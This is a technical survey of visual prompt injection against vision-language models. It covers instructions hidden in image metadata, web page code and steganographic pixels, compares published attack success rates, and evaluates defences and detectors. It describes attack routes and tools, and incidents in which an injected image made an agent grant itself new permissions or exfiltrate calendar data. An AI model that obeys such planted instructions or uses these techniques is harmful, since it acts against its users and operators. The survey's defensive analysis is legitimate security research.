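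## Metadata and other data hidden in the image file

Perturbations rarely deliver an exact sentence, but an image file can carry one as ordinary text alongside the pixels. An attacker can type an instruction into a photograph's description field without changing the picture, so people looking at the picture won't see it. The model receives the text only if the software that processes the file passes it on.

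### What comes with a picture

EXIF holds the details that cameras record and has free-text fields for a description or comment. IPTC fields, which news agencies use, hold captions, credits and keywords. Adobe's XMP format can hold much the same information and lets programs add their own fields. The file name can also hold a short instruction.

A web page can also attach text to an image, such as a visible caption or alternative text (alt text), which describes the image for people who use screen readers. On sites that let users describe the images they upload, an attacker can write this text without controlling the page.

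| Text | Location | Who might notice it in ordinary use | Does saving only the pixels to a new file remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXIF, IPTC and XMP fields | inside the image file | someone who opens the file's properties | yes |
| File name | the file system or the upload request | anyone who sees the file in a list | no |
| Alt text | the web page's code | people using a screen reader | no |
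| Caption | the visible web page | any reader | no |

(Some programs store XMP in a separate file next to the image, which saving the pixels would leave untouched.)

### A pipeline that drops the text

Anthropic's *Vision* says that Claude "does not parse or receive any metadata" from images, so an instruction in a JPEG's description field should not reach the model. If a developer sends the whole file as encoded data, the metadata travels to Anthropic's servers with the picture. The model then processes the picture in patches 28 pixels wide, after any resizing.

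The documentation's formula for the cost of an image fits this account. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels takes

$$\left\lceil \frac{1000}{28} \right\rceil \times \left\lceil \frac{1000}{28} \right\rceil = 36 \times 36 = 1{,}296$$

visual tokens. The formula uses only the width and height, so a thousand-word description in the file would add nothing.

The same reasoning applies to any model that receives only decoded pixels. Let $D$ be the decoder that turns a file into pixels and $E$ the vision encoder. If files $f_1$ and $f_2$ differ only in their descriptions, then

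$$D(f_1) = D(f_2) \quad\Rightarrow\quad E(D(f_1)) = E(D(f_2))$$

and the model has no way to tell them apart. A few fields can affect the pixels, such as the orientation tag, which a decoder may use to rotate the picture. Those fields hold settings, and a decoder that applies them doesn't pass on any sentences.

### A pipeline that passes it on

ractogateway is a Python library that includes tools for retrieval, in which an application searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages that match a user's question. Its image reader turns each image file into a text document that lists the picture's size, format and EXIF tags. The library's reference page shows that ractogateway includes EXIF by default and leaves the pixels out of the document.

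To attack an application built this way, someone could put an instruction in a photograph's description field and add the photograph to a shared folder. The image reader copies the description into a document, which the application indexes. When a user later asks a question that matches the document, the application puts the text in the prompt. The model receives the injection as ordinary text, so it doesn't need to be a VLM. The attacker has to guess what users will ask, because the instruction stays in the index until a search selects it.

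This design would allow metadata injection, but the library's documentation doesn't describe an actual attack. It also doesn't show whether any particular application passes the text to a model, or whether the model would obey it.

Instructions hidden in metadata can also reach an agent through the output of programs it runs. If a user asks where a photograph was taken, the agent might run a metadata reader, which prints the description, including any instruction planted there, along with the coordinates. Digital forensics is especially exposed because investigators routinely extract metadata, and Breitinger and colleagues list EXIF as a place to plant instructions for that reason.

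### What the vendors say

OpenAI's guide for developers says that its models don't process original file names or metadata, and its *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* says the same about the ChatGPT app. Google's equivalent guide for Gemini, *Image understanding*, doesn't mention image metadata, so it's unclear whether Gemini processes it. One of the guide's examples uploads a file with a display name and then refers to the file by its address and type, without explaining whether the model receives the name. Developers who need to know would need to test Gemini themselves.

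The statements by Anthropic and OpenAI cover only what the vendors do with an image. A developer who extracts the description from the file and pastes it into the prompt bypasses that protection. OpenAI also lists its statement as a limitation, alongside rotated text and miscounted objects, so it is better read as a description of current behaviour than as a security guarantee.

Developers can check whether an application passes image metadata to the model by putting a different made-up word in each metadata field and searching the final prompt for those words. Asking the model whether its input contains them is less reliable, because a model can receive a word and not mention it.

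### No success rate for image metadata

None of the experiments described so far put an instruction in an image's metadata, so there is no measured success rate for metadata injection to compare with those for the other methods. The rate would be the product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{text reaches the prompt}) \times P(\text{model follows it} \mid \text{text reaches the prompt})$$

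The probability that metadata text reaches the model depends on the application. It is zero if the model receives only pixels, and close to one if the application copies the image description into every prompt. The best available guide to whether the model then follows the text is the success rate of typed injections, which ranged from 0% to 100% across models in *Render Before Reading*. Metadata text might succeed less often than other typed text if a label such as "image description" helps the model recognise it as data.

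### Instructions in the code of web pages

The evidence is better for text hidden in web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. After checking the matches, they confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million addresses. Cases from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet servers, brought the total to 15,387 injections.

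| Carrier | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers, which servers send along with a page | 7,887 | 51.3% |
| Ordinary HTML elements | 4,608 | 29.9% |
| Structured data, mostly for search engines | 1,996 | 13.0% |
| Comments in the code | 675 | 4.4% |
| Page metadata | 221 | 1.4% |

Page metadata here means a page's title and descriptive tags, many of which supply link previews. It doesn't include EXIF or other fields in an image file. The study mentions alt text as a carrier but gives no count for it, and it lists only one injection in an image element. Its software searched text, not images, so the 1.4% doesn't measure how often attackers use image metadata. It also isn't a reliable estimate for page metadata on the ordinary web, because the researchers used Censys and Shodan to look specifically for injections.

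The purposes also differ from those of most laboratory attacks. Site owners already use many of these injections, which they wrote themselves, to keep AI systems away from their content. More than 4,000 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 were meant to expose bots. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or system prompts.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models. They gave each model the page in four forms and asked for a summary.

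| Form of the page | Injection followed | Run ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Models followed injections most often in plain text, where nothing showed that an instruction came from a hidden part of the page. Many runs failed because the longer forms exceeded a model's input limit. Excluding failed runs raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4%, so failures alone don't explain the gap between HTML and plain text, although they were most common among the small models that were also easiest to attack. The plain-text rate may even be too low. Converting a page to text usually drops comments, headers and metadata tags, so some of the 100 instructions probably never reached the model in that form.

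This result suggests that an application that passes image metadata to a model should keep the field's name, because a description pasted into a paragraph looks like any other text. But the label doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore an injected instruction. Khodayari and colleagues observed six cases in which a model identified an instruction as an injection and still followed it.

### What encoders detect about the camera

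Vision encoders can pick up some of the information that EXIF records without reading EXIF. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues tested 47 encoders. They processed pictures in known ways, such as with different amounts of JPEG compression, computed an embedding of each result, and trained a simple classifier to identify the processing from the embedding alone.

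With CLIP-type encoders, which many VLMs use, the classifier could exceed 80% accuracy for compression, sharpening and resizing on one standard image collection. Random guessing would have been right 17% of the time for compression, which had six levels, and 33% of the time for sharpening and resizing, which had three each. Encoders trained only on images generally retained less of this information.

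To test for traces of the camera, the researchers collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr with their EXIF data. They masked 90% of each photograph so that the classifier couldn't rely on its subject. With most CLIP-type encoders, the classifier could still tell smartphone photographs from others more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

In these tests, EXIF data only supplied the correct answers for the classifier. The encoders received only pixels, so changing the camera model in the EXIF field would not change the embedding. Cameras and compression do affect the embedding, because they leave small regular patterns in the image. The classifier also had to learn from many labelled examples and could only choose from a short list of categories, which is very different from reading a sentence.

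The traces could still interfere with some defences. Ramos and colleagues found that the similarity of two embeddings depends on JPEG quality as well as image content. A scanner that compares an image with a compressed copy of itself will therefore find some difference even when nobody has tampered with the image.

### Instructions hidden in the bits of pixels

Steganography hides a message in other data, such as a picture. A common method stores the message in the last binary digit, or least significant bit, of the picture's colour values. The value 200 is 11001000 in binary, and changing the last digit to 1 makes it 201, a difference nobody would see. A character usually takes eight bits, so a 60-character instruction needs 480 of the three million colour values in a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels.

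In the preprint *Invisible Injections*, Pathade (July 2025) claims that VLMs follow instructions hidden like this. The study tested eight models, including GPT-4V, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several small open models. Besides using least significant bits, it hid instructions by altering the frequency components that JPEG uses to store small blocks of a picture, and by having a neural network hide the message.

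| Method | Reported success rate |
|---|---|
| Hidden: neural network | 31.8% |
| Hidden: frequency components | 22.7% |
| Hidden: least significant bits, pixels chosen by a key | 18.9% |
| Hidden: all three combined | 24.3% |
| Hidden: simple least significant bits | 6.3% |
| Visible: adversarial patch | 19.7% |
| Visible: ordinary text on the image | 8.2% |

The reported rates were 15% to 18% for the three commercial models and 28% to 37% for four of the open ones. If correct, these results would mean that an attacker could send an invisible instruction to a closed model without access to its weights.

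### How a model could decode the message

To recover a message from least significant bits, a program has to know which values contain it, in what order to read them and how to turn the bits into letters. Pathade's method scatters the message over pixels chosen by a secret key and hides one to three bits in each, depending on the texture around it. The target model doesn't have the key, and ordinary training on captioned photographs wouldn't teach it this scheme.

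Resizing would usually destroy such a message anyway. Suppose four neighbouring values of 200, 201, 201 and 200 hide the bits 0, 1, 1 and 0. Averaging them gives 200.5, which the software rounds to 200 or 201. This leaves at most one bit in place of the four, and it doesn't reliably match any of them.

The frequency method has the same difficulty, because the reader must know which components to check and how the message changed them. The neural method uses a second network to recover the message, but the VLM doesn't contain that network. The training objective in the preprint rewards a picture that looks unchanged, a message that the second network can recover, success at evading detectors, and small changes to the pixels, but it doesn't include a VLM's response.

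Elsewhere, Pathade writes that the neural method is trained against the target model's features. That could explain some influence on the output, but the attack would then be optimised pixel noise, and the attacker would need a model's weights, which are unnecessary under the preprint's threat model. The preprint's general explanation is that altered patches affect the encoder's attention and so the final answer, but this is true of any change to an image and doesn't explain how the model turns hidden bits into words.

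An AI agent could plausibly read a hidden message by running a steganography program on the file, perhaps because a user asked it to look for concealed data, and receiving the message as text. The preprint does not describe such a setup.

### Whether the controls rule out other explanations

Much of the effect could be drift. The study counted an attack as successful if the reply showed "clear evidence" of the hidden prompt, judged by similar meaning and matching keywords. It defines three levels of success, from subtle influence to complete obedience, but does not report how many attacks reached each level. Liu and Lao, who excluded drift, found traces of the attacker's phrase in fewer than 1% of pairs of replies.

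Pathade's main control is a set of 40 "benign control prompts", with a success rate of 2.1%. Pathade doesn't explain what they contained. If they were harmless instructions, a model that could read hidden text should have followed them often, and the low rate would count against the claim. If they contained no instruction, the result is more reassuring, but it's unclear what counted as success. The study reports no comparison with images containing an equal number of random bits, which would show whether the message itself mattered.

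Several results are hard to reconcile with the claim that models decode the hidden text:

- Hidden messages worked about three times as often as ordinary visible text, although a model can read visible text directly.
- Scattering the bits with a secret key tripled the success rate of simple least significant bits, when it should have made the message harder to read.
- After three rounds of compression, noise and scaling, the least significant bit method still worked 11.2% of the time. Very little of the original message should have survived.

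The preprint's reporting also has problems. It describes the combined method as an improvement on the individual ones, but the combined method's 24.3% is well below the neural method's 31.8% and close to the average of all three. The abstract mentions 12 datasets, but the methods section lists six. In a test with 150 viewers, people picked out the altered image 54.2% of the time. Pathade reports that this did not differ significantly from chance (p = 0.089), but the stated confidence interval of 51.4% to 57.0% excludes 50% and implies a p-value of about 0.003.

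The 24.3% is therefore poor evidence that VLMs can read steganographic messages. A convincing replication would give each model the clean image, the image with a hidden instruction, and the image with random bits hidden by the same method. It would also hide different instructions in separate copies of the same image and check whether each reply matched the instruction in its copy.

### Tools

Metadata injection is easy to prepare. The free programs ExifTool and Exiv2 can edit metadata, and image editors such as Photoshop and GIMP can change description fields. The attacker doesn't need a GPU or access to the model, but must know or guess which fields the application reads. A website's upload form may be enough for adding alt text and captions.

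Steghide, OpenStego and the Python library Stegano hide messages in images. They make it easy to embed the data, but the recipient normally needs matching software, and often a password, to extract it.

### Stripping metadata and saving the image again

The simplest defence is to remove the metadata before anything else reads the file. ExifTool can do this. Alternatively, an application can decode the picture and save only its pixels to a new file, which also discards any data added after the end of the image. The application should then check the new file for metadata, because some programs copy it across when they save an image. If an indexer has already read the original description, cleaning the file won't remove the instruction from the index.

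Stripping metadata has some drawbacks. A photograph can appear sideways if the software deletes the orientation tag without first rotating the pixels. The file may also lose its copyright notice and any record of where the picture came from. Forensic investigators can't discard metadata, because it may be evidence.

An application that needs metadata can keep only the fields it uses and check their format. A date, an exposure time or a pair of coordinates has a fixed format with no room for a sentence. Descriptions and comments are riskier, but they are already text, so an application can screen them for instructions or mark them as untrusted without running OCR. The same measures apply to file names, alt text and captions, which remain after an application cleans the image file. Deleting all alt text would be a poor solution for an assistant that serves blind users.

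Re-saving an image, especially with JPEG compression, also disrupts steganography. Randomising every least significant bit would destroy a message stored only there and change each colour value by at most one level. In Pathade's tests, heavy JPEG compression cut the reported success rate from 24.3% to 11.7%, but it's doubtful that the remaining successes came from hidden messages.

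## The methods compared by stealth, strength, difficulty and tools

The table below rates the four methods and two borderline cases, image scaling and steganography, on the same scale. Image scaling shares features with several methods because it hides legible text behind pixel changes. Steganography hides text that a model may not be able to read.

The strength ratings are for exact goals on recent closed models unless the table says otherwise. Low strength means a success rate of about 10% or less, and high means more than 50%. Difficulty is low if ordinary software is enough, medium if the attacker needs a specialised tool or many queries, and high if someone has to optimise pixels using a model's weights. Ratings marked "unmeasured" are not based on a direct experiment.

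| Method | Stealth to people | Stealth to scanners | Strength | Difficulty | Attacker's access | Typical tools | Best-matched defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rendering | low (unmeasured) | low | medium to high if adapted, low if fixed | low if fixed, medium if adapted | black-box | image editors, Pillow; PAIR for adapted wording | OCR, with the text marked as untrusted |
| Visual styling | medium (unmeasured) | medium | high on some models, zero on others (partly older models) | low | black-box | Pillow, Segment Anything Model | raising the contrast before OCR |
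| Feature alignment | medium (one small test) | high for OCR, lower for noise detectors | high on open models, low on closed ones | high | white-box, or a surrogate | PyTorch, CLIP encoders | filtering or compression |
| Metadata injection | high (unmeasured) | low | zero, or that of typed text (unmeasured) | low | black-box | ExifTool, Exiv2 | removing free-text fields |
| Image scaling | high (unmeasured) | high at full size, low once shrunk | that of direct rendering (unmeasured) | medium | black-box, plus the resizing method | Anamorpher | no resizing, or a preview of the reduced image |
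| Steganography | high (one preprint) | high for OCR (unmeasured) | doubtful (one preprint, older models) | low | black-box | Steghide, OpenStego, Stegano | saving the image again |

### Reasons for the ratings

The ratings for stealth to people are the least certain, because hardly any researchers showed their images to viewers. Direct rendering rates low because it worked best on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 when the text filled a line at the top of a page in high contrast. Visual styling rates medium because it succeeded most often with its more visible letters. For feature alignment, viewers who compared two altered web pages usually picked the one with a perturbation of 16/255 as malicious, but they might have missed it without a second page beside it. Metadata injection leaves the picture unchanged, and image scaling leaves little more than odd texture at full size. In the one preprint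 on steganography, viewers did only slightly better than chance.

An attack's stealth against scanners depends on what the scanner inspects. OCR easily finds ordinary text but misses some faint text. It finds nothing in a perturbation unless it contains letter shapes, though detectors that look for noise do better. Any program that lists metadata will show an instruction in a description field. In an image-scaling attack, OCR can miss the text in the full-size file but find it in the reduced copy. Steganography leaves no letters for OCR to find, but a specialised detector might still detect it.

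Direct rendering has the best evidence for its strength. Adapted wording produced the attacker's tool call in 47% to 85% of tasks on three commercial models, while fixed wording describing the attacker's wish did so in 0% to 18%. No single rating fits visual styling, because the faintest text worked 77% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro and never on the other two models. In *MIRAGE*, feature alignment got web agents to choose the exact action in at least 70% of cases on open models and in 8% to 13% on closed ones. The ratings for metadata and image scaling are inferred from how models treat the same words when they are typed or legible in a picture. The 24% success rate reported for steganography comes from a preprint whose controls don't show that any model read the hidden message.

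Typing text into an image or a metadata field takes minutes, which explains three of the low difficulty ratings. Embedding a steganographic message is just as easy, although the attacker has no known way to make the model extract it. Adapted wording needs up to 1,600 queries per image, and image scaling requires testing how the target shrinks pictures. Feature alignment is rated high in difficulty because the attacker has to choose surrogate models and get research software to work, even though the code is public and a gaming graphics card is enough.

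Each defence targets the place where the instruction is located. The defence against feature alignment is the weakest, because ordinary compression barely affects the newest perturbations that change how a model describes a picture.

### Why published success rates do not form a ranking

The table rates strength in words because the published percentages measure different things. In its own paper, CoTTA, which combines faint letters with a perturbation, made GPT-5 answer "none of the above" to 58% of science questions and Gemini 2.5 to 79%. *Repeat-After-Me* tested CoTTA on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with a tool call as the goal, and CoTTA succeeded 0% and 10% of the time, respectively. The second test used newer models, but it also changed the goal from a short, plausible answer to an exact function name with exact arguments.

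Rates can also vary with the attacker's phrase within a single study. Liu and Lao's perturbations for seven phrases changed the wording of replies almost equally often, in 66.2% to 66.5% of pairs. But the rate at which traces of the attacker's content appeared ranged from zero for the phrase about ignoring previous instructions to 1.6% for the web address and the advertisement.

The number of tries matters as well. If each try has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

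$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A success rate for the best of 1,600 tries can't be compared with a rate for one finished image. With $n$ = 1,600 independent tries, a 0.04% chance of success per try gives a 47% chance that at least one succeeds, which matches the rate for adapted text on Claude Opus 4.7. The 0.04% is not an estimate of how well the winning image works, because the real search used earlier failures to adjust later tries, and the winning image may work again when reused.

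Comparisons are more reliable when one team runs several attacks on the same models with the same goals. Two studies did this for text and perturbation attacks.

### Text and noise tested on the same agents

*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (April 2026) starts from the premise that an agent should obey some of the text it sees, which most work on prompt injection leaves out. A driving agent should stop at a "Road Closed" sign even if the user told it to drive on, but it shouldn't turn right because a billboard says so. The researchers call the failure to tell these cases apart trust boundary confusion.

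The agents ran on seven models: GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One type of agent edits photographs, and the other plans household tasks for a robot. Each agent receives a typed request and a picture, then writes a plan from a fixed set of actions, such as selecting a region or picking up an object. The injected content is either helpful, such as a copyright notice or a warning that the microwave is out of use, or misleading, such as an instruction to make a different edit. The main tests used 250 cases for editing and 100 for the robot.

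An injection counted as successful if the agent's plan was closer to the injected goal than to the user's request, according to three measures of similarity. The test is lenient because a plan could differ from the injected goal and still count.

For the text attack, the researchers put bold white letters in the bottom right corner. They then tried six variants that added text before the instruction, such as a warning or a false claim that the user's task was finished. For the noise attack, they optimised a perturbation of 16/255 on the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with access to its weights and the agent's system prompt, and then tried it on two other models. The table gives success rates for misleading injections in the photo-editing agents.

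| Attack | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 1.5% | 3.0% | 8% |
| Text with the best added wording | under 6% | not reported | 29% |
| Random noise | 2.7% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Noise optimised on Qwen | 85–94% | 3–14% | 0–1.3% |

On Qwen, the optimised noise almost always worked and text almost never did. On GPT-4o, text was the only attack that worked more than occasionally. Even random noise had a 2.7% success rate on Qwen, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

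The 29% average success rate also depends heavily on the attacker's goal. The same wording replaced the edit with an unrelated question in 51% of cases, but got GPT-4o to make a different edit in only 9%. Adding a warning and an emoji to that wording cut the average to 5%, perhaps because the text had become too long to follow.

Some of the resistance to misleading text came from ignoring signs in general, including helpful ones. GPT-5 followed none of the misleading text in the editing test, but it also followed only 4% of the helpful cues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed misleading text slightly more often than helpful text, at 11.5% against 9.3%. All these models are now at least a year old, so the rates are better evidence of how the two attacks compare than of how current products behave.

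*Repeat-After-Me* made a similar comparison with newer models and the stricter goal of producing an exact tool call. Besides CoTTA, the researchers tested ARE, a published attack that optimises an image on four CLIP encoders. They also built TransferEns, which uses three open VLMs as surrogates and accepts larger images. Neither ARE nor TransferEns limited how much the pixels could change.

| Attack (tool-call success) | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
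|---|---|---|---|
| ARE | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TransferEns | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CoTTA | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Fixed legible text | 0% | 9% | 18% |
| Adapted legible text | 47% | 47% | 85% |

Unlimited changes to the pixels didn't help these attacks, so a larger perturbation budget probably wouldn't either. The researchers suggest that the number of possible outputs makes transfer harder. A classifier with $K$ labels has $K$ possible outputs, while a model with a vocabulary of $N$ tokens can write $N^L$ different strings of $L$ tokens. For $N$ = 100,000 and $L$ = 20, that is $10^{100}$. An attack that uses legible text has to make the model produce the same long string, but it probably has an advantage because the model can copy the string from the picture.

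The comparison favours adapted text because it had up to 1,600 tries and feedback from the target, while the perturbation methods never queried the target. Comparing them with fixed text is fairer, and the gap is then much smaller, with 0% to 18% for fixed text and 0% to 10% for CoTTA.

### Ratings that reverse

The results for Qwen and GPT-4o show why feature alignment needs two ratings. A company that builds its product on an open model should treat perturbations as a strong attack, because anyone can download the same weights. The attack is much weaker against closed models, at least for exact instructions. Privately fine-tuning an open model might also weaken it, since image jailbreaks have failed to transfer even between closely related models, but none of these studies tested fine-tuning as a defence against prompt injection.

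Metadata injection, by contrast, can become stronger when an application changes. An instruction in a photograph's description field does nothing if the model receives only pixels. But if a developer copies the description into the prompt, perhaps to help the model answer questions about where a picture was taken, the model receives the instruction as typed text. On a model such as Grok 4.3, which obeyed typed injections more often than ones shown in images, forwarded metadata could be stronger than direct rendering and much harder for people to notice. Forwarding the description would matter less on GPT-5.5, which resisted nearly all fixed typed attacks.

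In both cases, the same attack file receives ratings at opposite ends of the scale. To use the table, an organisation therefore has to know which model it uses and which fields its software forwards.

### A mitigation with separate steps for reading and judging

The trust-boundary study also tested a defence meant to keep helpful signs while rejecting misleading ones. It calls the model three times. The first call lists all text and symbols in the picture. The second compares them with the user's request and the safety rules for that setting, and decides whether they are helpful or misleading. The third writes a plan that follows the user's request and ignores the text if it was judged misleading, or follows the sign instead of the request if it was judged helpful.

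The table shows the results on GPT-4o across the seven kinds of text injection.

| Defence | Misleading text followed | Helpful text followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5–29% | 17–65% |
| OCR | 1–5% | 24–36% |
| A model that removes all embedded instructions | 0% | 0% |
| Three-step defence | 1–5% | 81–100% |

The three-step defence worked about as well as OCR against misleading text and preserved far more of the useful signs. With the defence in place, misleading text had an average success rate of 2.5% across all the models and both types of agent. The defence did less well with DeepSeek-VL-7B, which followed only 38% of helpful cues.

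On Qwen, the three-step defence cut the success rate of noise perturbations only from 85–94% to 34–56%. JPEG compression cut it to 3–8%, and reducing the number of colour levels cut it to 3–5%. These simple filters also removed helpful instructions encoded as noise, which the researchers count as a drawback. That loss hardly matters in practice, because nobody puts a real safety warning in an invisible perturbation. A system could compress the image first and then apply the three steps.

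The attack success rate of about 3% reported for the defence in the paper's introduction therefore applies only to text. The paper also claims certified robustness against bounded noise, which is hard to reconcile with an attack success rate of a third to a half at its own noise budget of 16/255.

The researchers argue that an attacker would have to fool both the reading step and the judging step, but they didn't test attacks adapted to the defence. The design might help an attacker who succeeds, because text that passes as a safety notice replaces the user's request entirely, and a false "do not enter" sign looks much like a real one. An attacker might also write instructions to the judging step directly, because the reading step turns the picture's words into typed text, which most models follow more readily than words in an image.

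### SALLIE and its reading of hidden states

Two detectors from 2026 aim to cover more than one method. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) detects attacks from a model's hidden states, the vectors its layers compute while processing an input. It needs access to those vectors, so it works only with an open model. Companies that use closed models could first screen inputs with SALLIE on an open model, but the researchers did not test that.

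SALLIE runs the input through the model once, without generating a reply, and takes the vector at the last position from several layers. At each layer, it finds the $k$ most similar vectors among about 65,000 stored examples and calculates the share that came from attacks. It then averages these shares over the chosen layers $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{l\in\mathcal{L}} \frac{\text{malicious neighbours at layer } l}{k}$$

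If three layers have 5, 4 and 3 malicious examples among the five nearest, the score is (1 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.8. SALLIE flags the input if the score reaches a set threshold.

The visual test had 646 attack images and 460 harmless ones.

| Model behind SALLIE | Visual injections missed | Visual jailbreaks missed | False alarms on images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-vision | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-4b | 32% | 24% | 0% |
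| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 59% | 100% | 0% |

The version on Phi-3.5 caught every attack, but its false alarms would be a serious problem in ordinary use. If 1 in 1,000 uploaded images were an attack, SALLIE would catch all 100 attacks among 100,000 images but also flag about 11,000 harmless images, or 110 for every real attack. Azov and colleagues had chosen the threshold to keep false alarms at or below 0.1% on their validation images, so the rate was more than a hundred times higher on new ones.

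A simpler calibration of the same model did much better, giving no false alarms and missing about 2% of attacks. But a defender would not have known in advance which calibration would work better on new images.

Gemma detected 99% of the images from VPI-Bench, a collection of injections for computer-use agents, but none of the 140 from Astra, which Azov and colleagues made by rendering typed injections as pictures. Part of SALLIE's training set came from WAInjectBench, which also includes visual injections in pop-ups, emails and messages, so some of the VPI-Bench images may have resembled images in the training set.

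All the visual attacks in the test were text in pictures, so the test didn't measure how well SALLIE catches perturbations. SALLIE could also screen metadata that an application forwards as text, but the Phi-3.5 version missed 32% of typed injections. Azov and colleagues report no tests of attacks adapted to SALLIE. An attacker with the same open model could, in principle, use feature alignment against the detector by moving the image's hidden states closer to those of harmless examples.

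### MPIDetector and its reviewing model

*MPIDetector* (Li and Li, 2026) prompts a VLM to review each input as a security analyst would. The VLM gets four worked examples, classifies the input as benign, suspicious or malicious, and gives its reasons. Li and Li count "suspicious" as an alarm. Since the method needs only a prompt, it works with closed models.

In one test, a vision-language model received 500 web pages altered by WebInject, an attack that changes the colours of a whole page. The model was prompted to examine noise and colour shifts separately from the words, then check whether the two fit together.

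| Reviewing model | Attack images caught | WebInject caught, special prompt | WebInject caught, ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98.9% | 99.8% | 66.2% |
| Doubao-seed-1.6-flash | 96.9% | 83.4% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 86.3% | 67.0% | 10.2% |

None of the models raised a false alarm on the 1,072 harmless images. But 1,000 of these were photographs of yoga poses, and the control images for WebInject came from the same set. Such photographs usually contain no instructions and don't look like web pages, so they can't show whether the detector would flag a normal page with grainy pictures, a form with printed instructions or a slide about prompt injection. The harmless examples of typed text were more like real web content, and the Gemini and Qwen versions wrongly flagged 25% of them. The Doubao version flagged none of them but missed 29% of the attacks.

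The attack images may also have been easy to detect. An OCR program with a simple list of suspicious phrases caught 88.3% of them with no false alarms, slightly more than MPIDetector caught with Qwen. The result for the special prompt is more useful, because the prompt raised detection of the perturbed pages on Doubao and Qwen from almost none to most.

Li and Li report no adapted attacks either. The reviewing model reads the attacker's words, so an attacker could include an instruction to return a verdict of "benign". A perturbation could also target the reviewing model's vision encoder, especially if the model is open, like Qwen.

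Like attack success rates, the two papers' miss rates can't be ranked against each other, because the papers used different models, prompts and images. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 75% of visual injections when Azov and colleagues used it as a reviewer with their own prompt, while the older Gemini 2.0 Flash missed about 1% of attack images in MPIDetector's test. Neither detector would reliably stop an image-scaling attack unless it received the downscaled image.

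### Limits on what the model may do

Detectors and filters have to recognise an attack, and that depends on where the instruction is. Limits on the model's permissions work later, after the model has already followed the instruction. For attacks that aim at an action, the chance of harm is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{delivered}) \times P(\text{followed} \mid \text{delivered}) \times P(\text{action possible} \mid \text{followed})$$

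The choice of method mainly affects the first two terms, while the application's design determines the third. If an assistant that summarises invoices cannot send money, no injected instruction can make it pay anyone, whether the instruction is written in large letters, encoded in a perturbation or placed in a caption field.

Such a limit has to be part of the software. The system prompts in *Repeat-After-Me* prohibited unrequested tool calls and the disclosure of private details, but the attack often succeeded anyway. If the application had offered no payment tool when the user asked about a scanned document, none of the models could have made a payment. The models also could not have revealed details that the application had never given them.

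In the attack on the OpenClaw assistant, the injected image made the agent write a new permission into one of its configuration files. When a later message asked for something the agent would normally have questioned, the agent allowed it because of the new permission. Making the configuration files read-only for the agent would have blocked this route, even if the model had fully obeyed the image.

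Many useful agents need risky tools, so an application can't always remove them. It can instead restrict how the agent uses them, for instance by allowing emails only to known contacts or payments only to saved payees. It can also separate access to private data from the ability to send it out. The calendar theft through Gemini CLI needed both calendar access and the ability to email a stranger, so blocking either would have stopped it.

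None of these studies tested the same agent with and without such limits, so the case for them is based on how tool calls work, not on measured reductions in harm. The limits also don't help when the answer itself is harmful. For example, a line of text in a medical scan can cause a model with no tools to wrongly report to a doctor that the scan is healthy.
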